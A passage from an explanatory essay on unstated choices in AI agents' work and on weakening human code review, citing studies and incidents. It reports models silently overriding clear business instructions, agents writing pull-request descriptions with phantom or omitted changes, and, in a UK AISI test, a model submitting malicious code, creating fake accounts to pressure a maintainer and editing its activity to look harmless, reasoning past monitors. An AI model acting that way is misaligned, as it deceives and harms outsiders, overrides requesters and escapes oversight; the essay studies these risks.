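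Gao and Xiao tested the method on ten published studies from a leading management journal. They reproduced every paper's original estimates, but some conclusions held up much better than others. For one paper, all 216 versions of the analysis gave a positive effect, though about half the published size. Statistical significance depended mostly on how the analyst defined the outcome. The effect was significant in 58% of the versions that used the paper's own definition and 2% of those that used another. For two other papers, no version supported the published conclusion.

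The most important choices often received little or no discussion in the papers. Five of the ten also contained an explicit reassurance that their own data did not support. One stated that the results were similar without a certain group, but dropping that group reduced the effect to about zero. When authors identified an important choice and argued for it, the checks often supported them. People wrote all these papers, so hidden choices like these are not unique to AI.

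The ten papers weren't a random sample, and a low score can mean only that a study had too little data. The bigger weakness is that the agents test only the alternatives they think of. When a second company's model repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on six papers. On one of the others, it never proposed a control for trends that the first model had applied throughout, and 46% of its versions supported the conclusion, compared with 10% of the first model's. In the cases Gao and Xiao observed, leaving out an alternative made the conclusion look more robust than it was. They recommend combining lists of alternatives from several models.

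For a data analysis, this method makes the rule *p* × *L* > *c* easier to apply. An agent usually has to guess whether a choice matters, but here it can run the alternative and compare the results. It almost certainly needs to flag a choice that reverses the conclusion, and probably doesn't need to flag one that leaves it unchanged. The ten assessments took a median of 3.2 hours of agent time and $56 each, which is little for an important analysis.

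Miao and colleagues offer a related measure, the *m*-value, which expresses how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. Agents first produce a large collection of analyses of the same data. If *t* is the reported result, then

*m* = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result ≤ *t*, share of analyses with a result ≥ *t*).

If 1% of the analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, *m* is 0.02. The better-known *p*-value instead measures how often data with no real effect would give a result this extreme under one fixed analysis.

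For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses by agents that had passed review, for about $100. If human researchers had reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results would have had an *m* below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and 40% among statistically significant results. This is consistent with researchers reporting their most striking findings, but they may also have had good reasons to use methods that agents rarely try. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that didn't appear in the agents' collection. A small *m* is therefore a reason to ask why the analyst chose that method.

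### Documents that change by accident

An agent editing a contract, ledger or report can alter content that nobody asked it to touch. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* using DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, music notation and computer code.

The method depends on edits that a second edit can undo. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order in the next task. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference is damage. A program written for each kind of document scores the difference by its meaning. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg carries no penalty, but changing it to 800 g carries a large one.

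After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best of the 19 models had lost an average of 25% of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 19%, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 27% and GPT-5.4 lost 28.5%. All 19 models lost about 50% on average. Python code was the only kind of document that most models preserved almost perfectly.

Models completed many round trips almost without loss and then lost 10 points or more in a single one, so someone who spot-checked a few early edits could easily conclude that the model was reliable. These large failures account for about 80% of the total damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept it but made it wrong, which is harder to notice because nothing is missing.

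Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the test as a stress test that doesn't measure whether users get what they need. Nobody checked the documents between edits, and commercial products often have safeguards that the test lacked. Giving four of the models basic tools for editing files made their results slightly worse, but Microsoft cautions that this simple setup doesn't represent a well-built product. Newer models have also overtaken every model in the test. OpenAI's score rose from about 15% to 72% of content preserved in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so the 25% figure is probably too high for the best models of December 2026.

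These are all errors, not choices. No requester would accept 800 g of butter, and comparing the new document with the old one is enough to reveal the mistake. The benchmark is relevant because it shows how easily a changed figure can go unnoticed in a document that otherwise looks finished.

### Documents that change on purpose

Sometimes a model changes what the requester clearly asked for. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as writing up payment terms the parties had already negotiated. It counted a *silent override* whenever a model weakened or altered an instruction without flagging the change.

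Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 43% of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%. The other 13 models averaged 6%, and the highest of them, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, reached 14%. For legal documents, the two Claude models had a combined rate of 71%, compared with 20% for the rest. Figures for single areas of business are rough because the 145 requests were spread over 12 areas, with only about a dozen in each.

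In the terms used for coding agents, these changes are departures from the request. They differ from the checkout example because the requester had already settled the question. Some may have been improvements. A lawyer who thought a payment term was unwise might also suggest a softer one, but would point out the change in a covering note and let the client decide. If the softer term appears in the draft without a note, the client may sign away something they had negotiated.

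AlShikh also challenged the Claude models about 65 of the overrides. In 75% of these conversations, the model's replies included an admission that it had substituted its own judgement. Like the PocketOS agent's "confession", these admissions are weak evidence of what caused the overrides.

### Clauses that nobody chose

A draft can also settle questions that the instructions don't address. Suppose a small firm asks an agent for a contract with a freelance designer, and gives only the fee and the deadline. The agent has to decide what happens if the project stops halfway, and who will own the designs. Leaving ownership out is also a decision, because the law then supplies a default that the firm may not expect.

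Direct evidence on choices like these is limited. Laban and colleagues measured accidental damage and AlShikh measured overridden instructions, but neither counted the choices an agent makes in a draft when the requester hasn't expressed a view.

Lawyers are a human precedent, since they have long written contracts by copying earlier ones. In *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013), the law professors Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott trace one standard sentence in government bonds, the *pari passu* clause, which promises that the bond will rank equally with the country's other debts. In 2000, a court in Brussels accepted a much stronger reading, under which Peru could not pay its other bondholders unless it also paid a hedge fund that had refused to join a debt settlement. Lawyers who worked on such bonds gave Gulati and Scott conflicting explanations of what the clause was for. Many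 thought the court was wrong, yet for years most new bonds kept the clause unchanged. In 2012, an American appeals court enforced a similar reading against Argentina, which defaulted two years later when it could not pay one group of bondholders without paying the other.

Inattention explains only part of this, because after 2000 many of the lawyers knew about the ruling and copied the clause anyway. Pointing out the problem wasn't enough to make anyone fix it. The case can't show how often an AI agent would do the same. But an agent that drafts from the most common wording could easily reproduce a clause like this one, and the requester would have even less reason than the lawyers to wonder what it meant.

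## Do agents' summaries and human reviewers bring the choices to light?

The lawyers who copied the *pari passu* clause at least had its wording in front of them. Someone who receives 800 lines of code from an agent usually starts with the agent's description of the change, and may read nothing else. A good description could reveal a hidden choice. If it doesn't, a colleague reviewing the code might still notice the choice.

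### Do the descriptions match the code?

Some descriptions are simply wrong. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for these among 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. They gave each pull request a score,

*s* = 0.3*a* + 0.4*b* + 0.3*c*,

in which all three parts run from 0 to 1:

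- *a* is high if the description is long enough for the amount of code that changed;
- *b* is high if the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests, really did change;
- *c* is high if its wording fits the type of task, such as fixing a bug.

Two of the researchers also labelled 600 of the pull requests by hand. The team set the cut-off at 0.61, the value that best reproduced these labels, and counted any lower score as a serious mismatch.

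By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a seriously mismatched description. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The score missed 45% of the mismatches the researchers found by hand, and about a quarter of the mismatches it flagged were false positives. Correcting for both errors would put the rate a little above 2%. This estimate is rough because the researchers picked the 600 to cover the whole range of scores, not to be typical.

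They then sorted 432 descriptions that they had judged partly or wholly inaccurate into eight types. The most common, at 45%, was the "phantom change", where the description includes a change that isn't in the code. Another 22% left out significant changes, and 19% were generic or placeholder text.

Leaving out a significant change is the type closest to a hidden choice, but the score detects it poorly. A description that is much too short but otherwise perfect loses at most 0.3 points, so it scores at least 0.7 and passes. The 1.7% is a reasonable estimate of how often descriptions are flatly wrong, but a poor estimate of how often they omit something important.

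Projects accepted 28% of the mismatched pull requests and 80% of the others. They took an average of 56 hours to merge the mismatched ones they accepted, and 16 hours to merge the others. Reviewers may have noticed bad descriptions and acted on them, but many of Copilot's mismatched pull requests may have been unfinished work that no project would have merged under any description. Copilot submitted 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects accepted only eight of those. Most of its inaccurate descriptions were phantom changes, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The association between mismatches and lower acceptance remained when the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

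The results for Cursor are more relevant to hidden choices, because just over half of its inaccurate descriptions understated the scope of the change. Projects accepted 68% of its mismatched pull requests and 73% of its others, a difference that chance could easily explain. With only 31 mismatched pull requests, this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that reviewers easily notice when a promised change is missing and have more trouble noticing an extra change that the description omits.

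### Agents compared with people

People write poor descriptions too, as Bacchelli and Bird's reviewers complained in 2012. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. It measured how similar each description was to its diff by counting shared words and by using language models to compare meaning. Agents' descriptions scored slightly higher on every measure. The average similarity in meaning was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people with one model, and 0.83 and 0.78 with another.

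Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found more mixed results. Developers save their work in steps called commits, each with its own short message, and a pull request can contain many commits. Agents' messages matched individual commits better than people's did (0.72 against 0.68), but their descriptions of whole pull requests matched the commit messages slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). The second comparison didn't check the descriptions against the code, so it can't reveal anything that both the descriptions and the commit messages leave out.

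All three studies draw on the same public collection of pull requests, so they don't confirm one another as strongly as studies of three separate samples would. The agents in the collection are also much less capable than those of late 2026. Still, the studies support the conclusion that agents' descriptions already matched the code about as well as people's did.

### How an accurate description leaves out a choice

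Suppose a shop asks an agent to clear inactive accounts out of its customer database. The agent treats an account as inactive if nobody has logged in for 90 days. Some customers pay for a subscription that renews automatically and haven't logged in for a year, so the program will delete their accounts. The agent could describe this change in at least three ways:

| Description | What the shop's owner learns |
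|---|---|
| "Adds a nightly job that deletes inactive accounts, with tests." | The job exists |
| "Adds a nightly job that deletes accounts with no login for 90 days, with tests." | The rule |
| "Deletes accounts with no login for 90 days. This includes paying subscribers who never log in. The job could skip them instead." | The rule, whom it affects and what else was possible |

All three are accurate, but only the third would make most owners stop and think. The second has the same gap as the sentence about blind review in Nikos's plan.

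Comparing the descriptions with the diff can't distinguish the third description from the other two, because the diff doesn't include the alternative. The third might even score lower than the second, since nothing in the code refers to subscribers. Ogenrwot and Businge acknowledge that their scores don't measure how well a reviewer understands the change.

Better-written descriptions would help only up to a point. A description has to be much shorter than the code, so the agent must leave out most of the choices it made. To pick the right ones to mention, it would need estimates of *p* and *L*, which agents are poorly placed to make. Agents do sometimes point out an alternative, as Claude Fable 5 did in its notes on home-made caches.

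### What happened to review when output doubled

A reviewer might catch what the description leaves out, but reviewers have more to read than they used to. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company placed no limit on their spending on AI tools.

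The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers active in April 2026 averaged 44 pull requests that month, up from 21 a month in early 2025. To find out how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This gave a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, so the researchers can't attribute it to AI or to anything else.

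The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The typical pull request also got longer, from 35 changed lines to 61. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
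| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The 50% in the third row represents many more approvals than before, because the total is much bigger. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals.

Applying the shares to the growth in volume gives rough totals. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number that human reviewers commented on rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

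A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and a written comment may be about a typo. Reviewers didn't give AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those that the company had labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Late in the period, the company began letting AI tools review and approve some changes without a person, so part of the decline was deliberate policy.

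One company with generous budgets can't establish a general trend, and public projects on GitHub seem to have moved the other way. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the rate for people's pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. But whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer.

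### What a steady revert rate leaves out

Less review at the company had no obvious effect on quality. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, so the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. If silent approvals were letting a lot of bad code through, that share should have risen. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature.

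This is fairly good evidence against a sudden wave of broken code, but much weaker evidence about choices that work as written but that the requester would have rejected. Before anyone reverts a change, somebody has to notice a problem, trace it to that change, and decide to undo the whole change rather than edit part of it. People probably wouldn't notice the problem with the shop's deletion job, because it runs every night without an error. The first sign of trouble may be a complaint from a subscriber months later. Even then, a developer would most likely add a line that excludes subscribers, and the records would show a bug fix rather than a revert.

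Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 changes break something and developers revert them all, while another 20 work but contain a choice the requester would have rejected. Careful reviewers might catch 15 of the second group, and reviewers who approve without reading would catch none. The revert rate is 2% in both cases. Less reading could even lower it, because fewer people would notice a change worth reverting.

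Less reassuringly, bug fixes per developer in the study rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones. They also sorted pull requests partly by title, and AI tools write titles in a more uniform style than people do, which may have affected the count. They caution that counting reverts and follow-up fixes misses defects, incidents and poor maintainability, and that the company may have applied its AI label to safer changes. They conclude that they can't rule out a loss of quality.

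### How reviewers decide what to read

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues asked reviewers at Microsoft how AI had changed their work. They interviewed 24 developers, most chosen for their heavy review load, and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Each question went to only some respondents, and the answers are their own impressions.

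Their answers suggest that descriptions of code changes have improved, but that authors have become less able to explain the changes. Forty-seven percent said that descriptions lacking the necessary context were less common than before AI-assisted coding, while 20% said they were more common. Forty-nine percent said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happened less often. An agent can clearly describe what the code does, but the human author may still not know why it works that way.

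One interviewee had asked authors about odd parts of their code and heard, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Another often can't tell whether something in a pull request was intentional and asks the author, "do we mean to do that?" The reviewer said that "often the answer is no". These reviewers are finding unstated choices as code review should, but the method works only if the reviewer asks about the right line and the author knows the answer or finds it out.

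Reviewers have less time to stop at each line. Among the survey's respondents, 35% said that at least half the time their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, and more of them thought this had become more common than less common. They manage by reading selectively:

- 57% concentrate on certain things within a pull request;
- 41% look at each one first to decide whether to review it in depth, wait for the author or skip it;
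- 40% sort their queue by importance or by where they can add most;
- 36% judge the risk of a change before deciding how much attention to give it.

Reviewers have traditionally judged risk by what they know about the author. An experienced colleague's code needed less scrutiny than a newcomer's. One interviewee said this no longer works because a senior colleague may have barely looked at the code they submitted, so every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's.

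Of the reviewers surveyed, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This shift could help reviewers find hidden choices. If tools deal with missing checks and untidy code, people have more attention left for whether the program does what anyone wanted, as several interviewees hoped. But a consequential choice can be small. The 90 days in the shop's deletion job is one number on one line, and a reviewer who looks only at how the parts fit together would miss it.

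### Distance from the code

Reading unfamiliar code is slow, and using an agent makes a developer's own project unfamiliar. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at one company. One described their understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level" and had spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Another compared reading the code to reading someone else's handwriting. Developers who write code themselves think about the alternatives as they go and can usually remember where the awkward decisions were, while those who receive finished code have to reconstruct those decisions from the result.

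When a reviewer asks an agent to fix one fault, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the reviewer has to read everything again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers coped by using four shortcuts. Each saves time, but none is much use for finding a hidden choice.

*They check the plan instead of the code.* Developers who had agreed a plan with the agent tended to assume that the agent had followed it. Checking only the plan misses any later decision by the agent, such as merging old and new data in Wang and Zhang's example. It also misses a choice in the plan itself if the developer, like Nikos, doesn't recognise it as one.

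*They trust passing tests.* One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people guaranteed that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. The shop's tests, like any tests written from Nikos's plan, would only confirm the choice.

Developers skimmed file names, functions' names and inputs, or the agent's summary for anything strange. This can reveal a missing file, but rarely a default that seems reasonable.

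*Reviewers defer to the agent on subjects they don't know.* A developer who didn't know a software library described giving in: "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Such reviewers are the least likely to know what the alternatives were.

One developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident if they agreed. This is a sensible check for mistakes that agents make at random, but it can miss a default that agents share, such as the Codex agents' tendency to measure trading volume in shares.

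A newer survey suggests that these habits are common. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (not the Wu of *AssumptionMiner*) questioned 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line reading could not keep up with what agents produce. The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers discarded about two-thirds of the original submissions as incomplete, duplicated or suspect, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general.

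To check an agent's code, 63% compared it with the requirements, which was the most common method. This finds errors, but not choices that the requirements leave open.

### Approving one command at a time

Agents that change live systems often leave no pull request to review. The main human check is then a permission prompt, in which the agent asks before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Users accepted 93% of these prompts in Anthropic's own data, as Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026) notes. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

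A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive person would approve 97% of them. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. To measure reviewers' attention, someone has to know which requests they should have refused.

In an Anthropic experiment reported by the website Hyrax, human testers faced a dangerous command 1,053 times and blocked it 143 times, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison, because it used the results to justify letting the classifier replace most prompts. Still, the decline within a session fits approval fatigue, and the human result is so low that people would probably still miss most of the commands in a moderately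 different test.

The experiment concerned dangerous commands, which are easier to define than unwanted choices. People reviewing a pull request have more time and context than people answering a prompt, which should help them catch problems. But anyone who understands a command that destroys data can see that it is objectionable, while a 90-day limit looks fine to a reviewer who doesn't think of subscribers.

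The closest controlled test of whether people notice an actual choice is the older one by Zhang and colleagues, in which most participants missed that a service had been replaced. Wu and colleagues cite another early experiment, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Both experiments predate current agents. Better models may make fewer bad choices, but that wouldn't make people better at noticing the ones that remain. None of these studies tested this directly by giving reviewers finished work from a current agent, with known unstated choices in it, and counting how many they raised.

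People review some of what an agent shows them more actively than the rest. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans may be wrong more often than individual commands, but they also arrive before the work is done, when changing direction is easy, and present many decisions together in ordinary language.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who did not (43%). This gap remained after the researchers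 allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. They can't explain it, but it suggests that warnings alone won't make people look more closely.

### When less review is reasonable

Reading every line that agents produce would waste a lot of time. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study was happy with "letting the agent just run wild" on a prototype whose design didn't matter. Another, who works on part of a larger system, reads and approves every line because colleagues rely on knowing exactly how that code behaves. Wu and colleagues likewise don't treat approval without close review as a mistake, since it can make sense for familiar or low-risk actions.

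The rule for flagging a choice can be adapted to reviewing one. Let *d* be the probability that a reviewer notices a bad choice and gets it changed, and let *r* be the cost of the review. Reviewing is worthwhile if

*d* × *p* × *L* > *r*.

A half-hour review costs $30 at the earlier rate of $1 a minute. If a prototype contains a choice that its owner has a 30% chance of disliking, and a bad choice would cost $50 to fix, even a reviewer who never misses anything saves only $15 on average, so the review isn't worth it. For the 30-day rule on deleting customer records, the expected loss was $4,200, so a reviewer who notices such a problem only one time in seven would still save $600 on average. High-stakes work is therefore worth reviewing even when reviewers miss most problems, but their misses are a good reason not to rely on review alone.

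The sum includes only the hidden choice. Review also catches errors and helps colleagues learn the code, both of which make it more valuable.

The decline in review would be less worrying if most developers, like the two above, skimped on it mainly where little was at stake. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they do. The researchers asked people how much independence they gave agents in 11 activities, from documentation to security work. The answers depended much more on the person than on the activity. Consistent differences between people accounted for 28% of the variation, and differences between activities for only 2%. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did.

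A reviewer also has to judge the stakes before reading the change, often from its size and description. The shop's deletion job is short and sounds like housekeeping. The stakes can also rise later, for example when a team puts a prototype into production. The pull request that does so shows only the lines that changed, so the choices that nobody reviewed in the prototype won't appear in it.

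## What changes if the choice was hidden on purpose?

The reviewer at Microsoft who asks authors "do we mean to do that?" relies on them to answer honestly. An agent that hid a choice by accident has no reason to mislead anyone, so asking it for the alternatives may reveal the choice. But someone who plants a backdoor expects people to look for it and wants them to mistake it for something else.

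The code may be the same whether the choice was hidden on purpose or by accident. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) describes a change that makes a program come out wrong under particular conditions. He writes that programmers would call the change a bug if it were an accident, but should call it a Trojan horse because it is deliberate.

### Thompson's argument

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave this lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. His argument depends on the difference between the source code people read and the instructions a machine runs, which a program called a compiler produces from that code. Thompson altered a compiler so that the Unix login program it produced would also accept a password he knew, even though the login program's own source code contained nothing unusual.

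Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have noticed the change. But compilers are themselves compiled, so Thompson made the altered compiler insert the same change whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then restore the original source, and the backdoor would survive with no trace in any source code.

Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect people from untrusted code: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this standard is impossible to meet, since it also covers the hardware. Programmers have since found that they can partly protect themselves by using a second, unrelated compiler and checking whether the results agree. This is consistent with Thompson's conclusion, because it tests the program that runs instead of relying on the source.

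He also suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. Reviewers do this when they check an experienced colleague's code less closely. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a record of good behaviour, but much of that record comes from tests that the model may recognise as tests.

### XZ Utils and the files nobody read

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. On 29 March 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund announced that it contained a backdoor, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Over several weeks, he had noticed problems on machines running a development version of Debian, a Linux distribution. Remote logins were using a lot of processing power, and a tool that checks how programs use memory reported errors. He first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's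 copy, but the backdoor turned out to be in XZ's own releases.

Part of the backdoor was in the packaged release archives that Linux distributions download, but not in the public repository, where people can follow each change. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), the two latest releases contained the compromised code, but someone looking through the repository would have seen nothing wrong.

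Reading could have exposed the change here, unlike in the case of Thompson's compiler. The evidence was in the release files, but people rarely read those because they assume that the files match the repository. Release files also often contain automatically generated material that the repository lacks, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious. The package that customers install can differ from the reviewed code in the same way when an agent both edits the code and builds the package. The pull request shows a reviewer the edits but not the package. A team can reduce this risk by building the package from the approved code on a separate system that the agent can't change.

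Trusting the project's maintainers didn't help much either, because the releases came from an account that had contributed to XZ for about two years and had become one of them.

Freund found the backdoor through its side effects, without setting out to review XZ. If the backdoor had run a little faster, he might not have looked. The case therefore provides almost no evidence of how often such changes get through, because changes that nobody notices aren't counted.

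### Why a detection rate for accidents doesn't carry over

Suppose a reviewer reads a project's main files closely and catches 80% of the flaws there, but skims everything else and catches 5%. If nine in ten accidental flaws are in the main files, the reviewer catches 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5% = 72.5% of accidental flaws overall. Someone who knows these habits and wants a flaw to survive will put it in a file that the reviewer skims, where it has a 5% chance of being caught.

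More generally, let *w*ᵢ be the share of accidental flaws that fall in part *i* of the project, and *d*ᵢ the fraction that reviewers catch there. The measured detection rate for accidental flaws is then Σ*w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. Someone who plants a flaw deliberately can choose the part, so the chance of detection can be as low as the smallest *d*ᵢ. Better reviewing doesn't necessarily raise that minimum. If reviewers catch 95% of flaws in the main files instead of 80%, the overall rate for accidental flaws rises to 86%, but the rate in the skimmed files is still 5%.

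In the worst case, a saboteur hides the flaw where no one looks. But a saboteur may misjudge where people look, or may be able to get the desired effect only by changing a file that everyone reads. Deliberate hiding can also leave traces that accidents don't, such as a stranger pressing hard for approval, so reviewers could even catch deliberate flaws more often than accidental ones. A test on accidental flaws can't show whether they do, and neither can a steady revert rate or a risk score trained on past incidents. Researchers have also evaluated code review against deliberately subversive models, which bears on the question more directly than any count of ordinary bugs.

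### Malicious code in a real pull request

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test as a security exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the conditions differed from those in which the public uses the models.

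In ten of the runs, an agent acted on the live internet, outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Claude Mythos 5, spread over nine of that model's 43 runs. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted a pull request containing malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

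The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team separately noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. By AISI's account, it was trying to finish a hard exercise, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. It also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. It misled outsiders, not the requester, but it used an ordinary artifact, a pull request, and tried to manipulate the review.

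In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the real people it was dealing with "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. To investigate whether the agent knew they were real, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They took the summary the agent was working from just before it submitted the code, and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the agent carry on or asked it about the situation.

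With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16 additions, it went on with the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that let the agent continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, though they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

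A person checking the agent's reasoning for signs of bad intent might therefore find only a mistaken belief. The researchers cite a separate incident at Anthropic, in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct because the model's reasoning appeared to justify it.

To check whether the behaviour was limited to one episode, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models, including Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 1% or less.

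The lower rates may partly reflect better recognition of tests rather than rapid progress, because the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that somebody was testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

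All of this concerns security exercises, where the assignment is to attack something, which is very different from routine work such as adding a login page. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary work by testing whether four leading models would sabotage research while acting as coding assistants. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage.

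### METR's qualified agreement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses the broader danger that the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It then makes claims about the models' aims and about the measures that would limit any harm, including reviews of pull requests. It concludes that the risk was low.

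Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for the evaluation group METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

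The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR's conclusions stayed the same.

The incident at AISI fits METR's reasoning fairly well, since Mythos 5, one of the models the risk report covers, tried to deceive people and failed. But this kind of argument has to be made again for each more capable model, because a model that is better at programming may also be better at hiding things. METR had much more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

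The threshold for a catastrophe is also high. A backdoor in one company's payroll system would be a disaster for that company, but it would fall far short of that threshold.

### Can anyone infer intent from the code?

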